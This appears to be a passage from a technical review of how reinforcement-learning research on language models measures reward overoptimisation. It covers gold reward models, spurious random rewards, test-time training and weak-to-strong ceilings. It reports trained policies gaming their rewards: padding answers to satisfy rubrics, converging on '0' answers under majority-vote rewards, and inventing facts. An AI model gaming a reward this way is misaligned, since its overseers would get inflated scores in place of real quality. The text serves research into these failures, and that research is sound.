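The gold score is correct by definition within the experiment, but the gold model is itself a reward model trained on noisy human labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's labels can also differ from what they want, and call this the main limitation of their work.

An example from their paper shows a gold model's error. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 1,000 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34, a drop one would expect from overoptimisation. From 30,000, it picked a muddled claim about water getting into potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer. One riddle is weak evidence about the average over many prompts.

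How much do such errors matter? *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and the same idea applies to a gold model. Let *H* be the quality that people would see. The gold score is *H* + *E*, where *E* is the gold model's error, and the proxy score is *H* + *E* + *F*, where *F* is the proxy's additional error. If the three terms are independent and normally distributed, then selecting responses with a high proxy score raises both quality and gold score, and

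$$\frac{\text{gain in human quality}}{\text{gain in gold score}} = \frac{\text{Var}(H)}{\text{Var}(H) + \text{Var}(E)}.$$

If the gold model's error has half the variance of true quality, people see two-thirds of the gain measured by the gold model. In this mild case, the gold model overestimates every gain by the same factor, so it still ranks methods correctly and its curve has the right shape.

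However, the assumptions behind that formula also imply that the gold score can never fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues make this point about the proxy's error, and they attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to how proxies behave on unfamiliar responses. For instance, a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The gold model also learned from a limited set of responses, so strong optimisation can lead the policy to produce responses that the gold model scores unreliably, even though researchers rely on those scores to detect the damage.

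The gold model may also share mistakes with the proxies. All the reward models in the original experiment started from GPT-3 models, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate long answers, a policy can exploit this without lowering its gold score. People probably share fewer mistakes with a proxy than the gold model does, in which case real overoptimisation would begin earlier than the gold curve suggests.

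### Noisy labels and ensembles

The original gold model was also unusually consistent, always labelling the higher-scoring response as better, however small the difference. The team tried sampling labels at random, but this gave noisier results. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so real comparisons carry less information. A label with a 25% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label that is always right.

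Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator with more variable labels. They made 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to several commercial language models, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They also collected 10,000 human comparisons so they could run the same training methods on simulated and human labels. With human labels, response quality rose with the learned reward model's score up to a point, then fell. The 13 noisy annotators reproduced this rise and fall, but a single GPT-4 annotator did not, so anyone relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer.

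The GPT-4 annotator agreed with people about as often as another person did, which made it the better stand-in by the usual measure. But its labels varied much less than human ones. Comparing single labels with the majority of three others gave an error rate of 0.10 for GPT-4, 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy simulation. A stand-in's rate of agreement with people therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will reproduce overoptimisation. Noise isn't necessary for the effect, though, since the original experiment produced it with perfectly consistent labels. Its proxies were smaller than the gold model, which may have been enough to make them exploitable.

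Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold setup to test a remedy for overoptimization. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. Their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and in half of the experiments 25% of the training labels were wrong. They trained five proxies instead of one, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

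With best-of-*n* and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members did not lead to overoptimisation, but taking the plain average did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL divergence penalty to avoid overoptimisation. A single proxy reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

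These results show that an ensemble can protect against errors that differ from one proxy to the next. Errors that all five proxies learned from the gold model would remain, and the gold score would not reveal them. A figure such as "75% improvement" is also hard to interpret, because reward scores have no natural zero and the percentage depends on where the scale starts.

A later experiment shows that ensembles don't always help. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the lower of the scores from two proxies, each from a different model family. Separate language-model judges preferred its responses to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on one proxy. This doesn't contradict the result from Coste and colleagues, because their ensemble had five members rather than two.

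### From the peak gold score to the best result for people

The peak of a gold curve is the best result from a given proxy as scored by the gold model, and people might prefer a different result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a gold model with 7 billion parameters to approximate true human preferences, and treats the gold model's ranking of three reward models as strong evidence about them. Dubois and colleagues tested this kind of inference by having people judge the models they had trained in simulation. Each figure below is the share of comparisons that a model won against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

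| Model | Simulated annotators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on labels from GPT-4 alone | not reported | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | not reported | 55% |

Training on noisy simulated labels gained ten points in simulation, but people saw no improvement. The simulator that reproduced overoptimisation most faithfully also produced a worse model than GPT-4 alone did.

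Yet the simulator ranked training methods much as human feedback did. The team scored each method once with simulated labels and judges and once with human labels and judges, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was still 0.94 when they included only the models they had trained themselves. A researcher could therefore use the simulator to choose PPO over a weaker method, then train the final model on human labels.

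A gold model can also put the peak in the wrong place. In the earlier example, the gold curve was *d*(1 − 0.25*d*) and peaked at about 150 samples. Suppose the gold model overrates responses by 0.1*d*², an error that grows as the policy moves away from its start. Quality as judged by humans then follows *d*(1 − 0.35*d*), which peaks at about 20 samples with a gain of 0.71. Stopping at the gold peak would yield a gain of only 0.60 in human-judged quality, although the gold score would be 1.00.

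Finding the gold peak requires an oracle, because it takes gold scores throughout training, and in real use a developer has to choose when to stop without them. The highest of many noisy measurements also tends to be too high by chance. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, guard against this by also reporting the average of each run's five best measurements. They found that between the peak and the end of training, policies lost an average of 60 or 130 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, depending on the type of proxy.

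Their study also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the gold model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The gold model then labelled data for two types of smaller judge, one that gave only a verdict and one that wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning judges matched the gold model's labels more often, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight settings.

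Raychev and colleagues checked this result by giving some of the stories to a larger judge. In the two settings they checked, the answer-only policies led by 135 and 269 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale implies that the gold model would choose their stories about 69% and 82% of the time. The larger judge chose them in 17 of 40 comparisons (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). The samples are small, and the larger judge came from the same model family, so the team rightly calls the check inconclusive.

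They suggest that the difference may have arisen because their gold model, itself an answer-only judge, shared preferences with the answer-only proxies. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others open the same way, although anyone who read a few dozen would notice.

### Second judges, panels and rubrics

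Recent experiments often add a second evaluator to check the gold model. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two gold models built on different model families. The two models agreed on 91.4% of pairs, but judges from a third family agreed with the gold score on only 85–86%. Both gold models belong to the same series of reward models, so their agreement probably overstates how reliable they are.

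The team also tested whether proxies favour responses from their own model family. The proxies scored these responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimisation did not widen the gap. Such a constant bonus would raise a whole curve without moving its peak. The test covered only policies and proxies that share a family, so a shared family between proxy and gold model could still have a different effect.

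The study's most troubling result is that even an accurate gold model can miss serious damage if its prompts don't cover it. Reinforcement learning raised the average gold score, which then levelled off without falling much. During the same training, one policy almost stopped answering simple factual questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Other policies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and similar things in 97–100% of tests. The gold models did give wrong answers lower scores, but the prompts used for the gold curve rarely asked questions of this kind.

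Other researchers have replaced the gold model with language models that apply a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each response with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from another model family. The paper calls the stronger judge "gold", but adds that it is not ground truth.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judged answers with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Each model's F1 score against human graders was about 80, within the range of agreement between people. They trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. When a weak judge supplied the reward, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39%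 to 65%. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

By that measure, using the stronger judge had largely solved the problem. The same panel then preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

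The human check did not reveal this, because it tested only whether the panel applied each criterion as people would, not whether an answer that meets the criteria is good. The panel's verdicts without the rubric also come from AI judges, but they show that a stronger evaluator can miss the same flaws as the reward if both use the same rubric.

Few of these studies have people judge the optimised responses directly. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) had two of its authors compare 200 pairs of responses drawn from different points in training. One preferred the trained policy in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, while an AI judge preferred it in 68.5%. Each person agreed with the judge on only about 75% of pairs, so many disagreements must have cancelled out to give such similar overall rates. Because the sample mixed early and late responses, the result can't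 show whether the judge became less reliable as training went on.

Absolute scores can be much less accurate. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate learning environments, the automatic reward averaged 0.54 on 128 pages, while human ratings averaged 0.25 on the same scale. Accuracy also varies by subject. A public reward model tested in *DualEval* predicted 71% of people's choices on mathematics but only 57% on coding, not far above guessing. A researcher who used it as the gold reward model in a coding experiment would learn little about what people prefer.

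### What the method can establish

The main argument for gold models is that they make overoptimisation cheap enough to study. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the setup as a simulation of the real problem, in which a small reward model imitates a much larger one instead of imitating people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 comparisons. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers roughly $300 per 1,000 comparisons, and at that rate one human label per comparison would have cost about $90,000. The gold model also scored more than a million responses for the evaluation.

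A second defence is that the original claims concern the shape of the curves and how it changes with the size of the proxy. These claims can hold even if the gold model's scores are somewhat wrong about quality, as long as they are hard to imitate in the same way as human judgements. The evidence for the curves' basic rise and fall is good, since Dubois and colleagues observed it with human labels and human judges.

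The evidence for the exact formulas is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate proxy, and used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic curve in *d*, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-*n*, fitted about equally well. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the gold score mostly levelled off, which they attribute to a penalty on KL divergence, and it fell further in a run with a weaker penalty. Gao and colleagues had found that this penalty acted much like stopping early, so a plateau is compatible with their results. It does show that a training run does not always reach the falling part of the curve.

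The setup is most useful for questions that need many controlled repetitions. Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak gain in gold score depends on the number of comparisons, which the original study had not established. They found that the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each further improvement takes many more comparisons than the last. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For their smallest proxy, however, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They left testing with human preferences to future work, so the law currently describes gains in gold score.

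## Training on the true reward as the upper bound

Some tasks have an exact reward, so researchers need neither a human judge nor a gold reward model to stand in for one. For example, a video game keeps score, and a program can check the answer to a maths problem. Researchers can hide this reward from the method under test and train the ceiling model directly on it. However, training on the exact reward doesn't always give the best result, and a method can come close to the ceiling without good supervision. In 2017, some simulated robots and game-playing agents did better with a learned reward than with the true one. In 2025, a language model rewarded at random gained nearly three-quarters as much as one rewarded for correct answers.

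### Robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. A neural network then learned to assign a reward $\hat r$ to each moment, so that the clip with the higher total was more likely to be the one people chose:

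$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r_1}{\exp \sum \hat r_1 + \exp \sum \hat r_2}.$$

The agent trained on this learned reward while people went on comparing new clips of its behaviour.

The team tested this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent. For comparison, they also trained agents on the true reward itself and on the choices of a simulated labeller, which replaced the people and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The simulated labeller helps show where performance is lost. If an agent trained on its choices does worse than one trained on the true reward, comparisons of short clips are giving the agent too little to learn from. If an agent trained on people's choices does worse than one trained on the simulated labeller's, the likely causes are human mistakes, disagreements and uneven working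 hours.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated labeller, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually somewhat less useful than simulated ones, but they were clearly better on the task with the four-legged Ant robot.

The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of simulated ones. The exception was Enduro, a racing game, where agents trained on human comparisons beat those trained on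 the game's own score.

### Why the true reward can lose

A true reward defines success but may give an agent little help in reaching it. In Enduro, an agent scores by passing other cars, which it rarely does when acting at random, so at first it has almost nothing to learn from. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing a car, so the learned reward gave useful feedback long before the first success, an effect called reward shaping. On Ant, the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than people's preferences.

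Christiano and colleagues suggest that shaping also explains why agents trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, since the learned reward was positive for any behaviour usually followed by high reward. In the robotics tasks, they also gave agents trained on the learned reward a bonus for varied actions, so part of the advantage may have come from extra exploration.

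Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* how much the frequency of feedback can matter. They rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably after a plateau of 40 steps, but a smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned. With 16 attempts at a prompt, a model at 3.5% has a 43% chance of at least one success, and a model at 0.5% has an 8% chance. Clay and colleagues also found that a reward for partial progress could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. An experimenter who used the all-or-nothing reward as the ceiling would have concluded that the smaller model could not learn the quotation.

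The ceiling also depends on the learning algorithm. In Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons beat the ceiling set by training the A3C algorithm on the true score, but only matched the one set by training DQN on it.

The upper bound for the robotics tasks also used a modified reward. The standard tasks penalise large twisting forces at the joints, but people cannot see these forces in a video, so the team removed the penalty. This made the comparison fairer to the human labellers, but it also removed a part of the task that human feedback would have handled badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well human feedback can replace a hand-written reward that depends partly on things people can't see.

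### Rewarding a language model at random

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers each mathematics question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training on correct answers as "an upper bound for reward supervision quality" and compares it with training on four poorer rewards. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems.

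The table gives the gain from each reward after 300 training steps. The last two columns give the performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from those gains, first with the untrained model as the floor and then with the randomly rewarded model.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points | PGR above untrained model | PGR above random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
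| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Wrong | A common answer that was incorrect | 24.1 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Format | Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 0.47 | −0.99 |

With the untrained model as the floor, majority voting recovers 93% of the gap, but rewarding wrong answers recovers 83%. The 93% therefore doesn't show that majority voting is an almost perfect replacement for an answer key, because a reward can recover most of the gap without being nearly as informative as the right answers.

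The random reward was a coin flip, which contains no information about which answers are correct, so the 21.4 points gained by that run must have come from something else in the training process. Much of the gain in the other four runs may have the same origin. All five runs used the same starting model, algorithm and training questions, except that the run with wrong answers used only the questions on which the majority vote was wrong. On this test, the ceiling mostly measures how much training can bring out of the model, whatever the reward, so a method can come close to it with very poor supervision.

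Using the random-reward model as the floor asks how much a reward adds beyond this effect. Correct answers add 7.7 points, about a quarter of their original gain, and majority voting adds 5.7. If *r* is the PGR of the random reward, the adjusted figure for any other reward is

$$\text{PGR above random} = \frac{\text{PGR} - r}{1-r}.$$

The adjusted figures are less precise because the remaining gap is small. When Shao and colleagues varied the probability of a random reward, the gains ranged from about 15 to 20 points. If the control had gained only 15 points, the adjusted PGR of majority voting would have been 0.86 instead of 0.74. The subtraction shows only the benefit of rewarding correct answers instead of rewarding at random in this set-up. It doesn't divide the correct-reward run's gain into 21.4 points of one kind of learning and 7.7 of another, because that run may have improved in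 a different way from the control.

### Why random rewards worked on Qwen

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%.

Shao and colleagues then encouraged the model's habit of using code without rewarding correct answers. Making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training. Rewarding the model only for including the word "python" raised it at least as much. When they rewarded correct answers, the use of code rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so the model probably learned something in this run that it did not learn from the random reward.

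Other models had no such habit to strengthen. Llama models and the base version of OLMo2-7B wrote little or no code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its responses, but those responses were correct about half as often as the ones without code. Spurious rewards almost never improved these models and sometimes made them worse. An experimenter who tested only Qwen would have reached a conclusion about rewards that did not apply to other models.

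It is less obvious how coin flips could strengthen any habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of response *i*, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With random rewards, every response has an expected advantage of zero, so training discourages good behavior as much as it encourages it.

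Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far the model can move in one round of training. In their set-up, GRPO stops pushing up the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once it has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and over many steps the model concentrates on what it already tended to write. When the team removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs still improved by chance.

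### Test-time training and leaked answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which is also based on majority voting. The model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question 64 times, treats the most common answer as correct, and earns a reward for matching it. This answer can change as the model improves. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a harder competition, but fell slightly on a test of graduate-level science.

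Zuo and colleagues compared the method with two upper bounds. One was the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote, which they expected to be a limit because it supplies the first labels. On one test, a smaller Qwen model ended more than 20 points above that accuracy. Better labels later in training can explain part of the gap, since the initial vote limits only the first labels.

Their other upper bound, "RL (leakage)", was a model trained on the test questions with the correct answers. On MATH-500, test-time training came close to it. The maximum attainable score is 100%, since a lookup table of the answers would reach it. The leakage run presumably scored well below that, because it finished close to test-time training. The comparison shows that majority votes worked nearly as well as correct answers in this training process, but not that either run made full use of the model or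 the answers.

Random rewards had added 21.4 points on the same test with the same model, which suggests that majority votes may not account for all of the 36.7 points that test-time training gained. The experiments used different training questions, so the first figure can't simply be subtracted from the second.

Zuo and colleagues also report that the rewards were surprisingly accurate. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so varied that, even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and so correctly received no reward. For a model that is right about 13% of the time, though, a rule that never rewards anything would already be about 87% accurate. Such a rule teaches the model nothing, as Shao and colleagues confirmed when they set the probability of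 a reward to zero.

Studies disagree on whether training on majority votes works outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues reran test-time training on ten models and found strong gains for Qwen but, with few exceptions, none for the others. Zuo and colleagues report a rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 for a Llama model and smaller gains for Mistral and DeepSeek models. Training settings may explain the disagreement. Zuo and colleagues found that the method can fail with an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size, and Shao and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune these settings for each new model.

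Majority voting can also fail when training continues long enough. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer "0" to different science questions, because unanimous responses always earned the full reward. In two examples, the model reached the correct answer in its reasoning but gave "0" as its final answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour another answer. Taking more samples helps only with the second cause.

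### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had underestimated the untrained models. Better prompts, better answer extraction and recommended sampling settings raised the untrained models' scores, sometimes above those reported after training. If so, the training may mainly have taught the models to cope with the test format.

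Results from both teams support this concern. With the Python prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.4%. Measured from that score, the gain from correct rewards would fall to 14.1 points and the gain from random rewards to 6.4. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team report that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, only two points less than the unadjusted gain from random rewards.

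Zuo and colleagues' results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also suggest that its starting score was artificially low. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 questions, less than the 32.5% it scored on the second-hardest group. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest questions, and its average response to them had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. Many of its earlier responses may have failed because they reached the 3,072-token limit.

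Shao and colleagues reply that their findings hold across several prompts, even though the starting score varies a great deal. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores. They did not test each model before and after training under the same improved conditions, which might also have raised the trained models' scores. Their objection is still strong enough that the 29.1 points should not be read as an improvement in mathematical reasoning.

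### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Another objection is that Qwen may have learned the test questions before the experiments. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards helped it recall memorised material. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none.

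Shao and colleagues' own results also support this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, two-thirds of the 15.3-point gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to identify layers inside Qwen that switch it from reasoning to recall.

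Memorisation would distort the ceiling too, because a model trained on correct rewards can also recall answers. But it does not seem to fully explain why spurious rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two reasoning tasks, where it almost never wrote code. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also argue that random rewards can help without contamination. They propose that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. In their account, clipping makes the model more confident, but confidence alone doesn't improve its accuracy.

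### What the 2026 experiments settled

The clearest evidence that memorisation alone does not explain the gains from random rewards comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2, taken from different points in its original training, on new synthetic arithmetic problems whose answers the model could not have memorised. Near the end of the main phase of the original training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on a more selective mixture of data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

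Mao and colleagues also trained two of these copies on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. Chen and colleagues' account alone does not easily explain this difference, because both copies had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance. Something about the model itself must affect how it responds to training.

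The same study shows that a starting score can be a poor guide to the ceiling. Two copies of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% before training, but after training on correct rewards, their best runs scored 8.5% and 55%. The task, reward and starting score were the same, so the difference between the ceilings came from the models.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards can improve performance when training covers a narrow subject and the model is already likely to answer correctly. With a broad mixture of prompts, random rewards made the model's output more erratic and reduced its abilities. Mao and colleagues replaced maths questions with random tokens and found that some runs still improved, from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, scores stayed between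 14.5% and 23%.

By 2026, Shao and colleagues had become more definite about the cause. Their revised abstract gives clipping as the main explanation and warns that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* still treats the cause as an open question, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. The 2026 experiments do show that random rewards can produce large gains without leaked answers, and that the size of the gains depends heavily on the starting model and the prompts.

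A random-reward control therefore has to use the same model and prompts as the method under test, and it needs more than one run. Of Mao and colleagues' eight random-reward runs on the most responsive OLMo-2 checkpoint, four reached 59–77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the later phase of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

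## Training on correct labels as the ceiling for weak supervision

Weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model supervises a larger one, use labels instead of the rewards used in the experiments above. Burns and colleagues published the design in December 2023, and its ceiling became the most widely copied in alignment research. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, starts from the same training runs and cites other papers that had already adopted them.

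Each experiment produces three models:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its test score is the floor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The team ran the experiment in three settings. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

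| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this answer or statement correct? | What is the best first move? | Which response did people prefer? |
| Source of correct labels | 22 public datasets | Puzzle solutions from lichess.org | Human comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models |
| Weak labels | Supervisor's probabilities | Supervisor's most likely move | Supervisor's probabilities |
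| Training | 2 epochs | 5 epochs | 1 epoch |
| Early stopping for the student | When accuracy against held-out weak labels is best | None | None |

The team turned every language dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. They also kept questions about the same passage in the same half of the data, so the supervisor never labelled a passage it had trained on. In chess, the supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test set had 5,000.

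### How much of the gap the students recovered

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even when the supervisor was far smaller, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

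Burns and colleagues then looked for ways to stop students copying their supervisors' mistakes. Their most successful method on the language tasks was an extra training term called the confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f_t).$$

Here *f* is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the weak label, and $\hat f_t$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded predictions, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and stays there. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students.

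The method uses a small piece of oracle information. It sets the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of the student's answers become "yes", which is the correct share because the team had balanced the datasets. A developer without correct labels would have to estimate that share from the weak ones. Burns and colleagues report that this balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but helped significantly in a few cases.

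A student with a PGR of 80% can still perform like a model from the previous generation. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that a GPT-2-level supervisor could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", and in the same sentence put the result close to GPT-3.5's level. Both descriptions fit the language results, because GPT-2-level models are so much worse than GPT-4 at these tasks that closing most of the gap can still leave a student near GPT-3.5. Someone who saw only the percentage would probably imagine a much better student.

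The best method for chess was to have a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a still larger one, and so on up to the largest student. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

### Does the ceiling show everything the model can do?

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task". The 2023 version of their paper also equates it with "everything the strong model knows", a phrase they dropped from the 2024 conference version. If the description were accurate, the distance to the ceiling would be the room left for improvement. The paper's experiments give several reasons to doubt the description.

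The clearest example of a ceiling that could be raised comes from reward modelling. Before training on any preferences, the team fine-tuned some models to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the responses that people had ranked worst, without showing them the rankings. This extra step, called generative fine-tuning, improved both the students and the ceiling. The extra text may have taught the model something new, in which case the second ceiling belongs to a more knowledgeable model. Even so, the original ceiling, which came from training on human preferences without this step, was not the best score the team could get from the same base model and conversations.

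They handled this well by comparing the improved students with a ceiling model given the same extra step. Suppose the floor is 62%, the improved student scores 65%, and the step raises the ceiling from 70% to 72%. The student's PGR would be 0.38 against the old ceiling but is 0.30 against the new one. With the adjusted ceiling, generative fine-tuning still raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR also improved when the supervisors were given the extra step. They describe no such adjustment for the confidence loss, although discouraging a model from copying wrong labels might also help a ceiling model when some of the "correct" labels are wrong.

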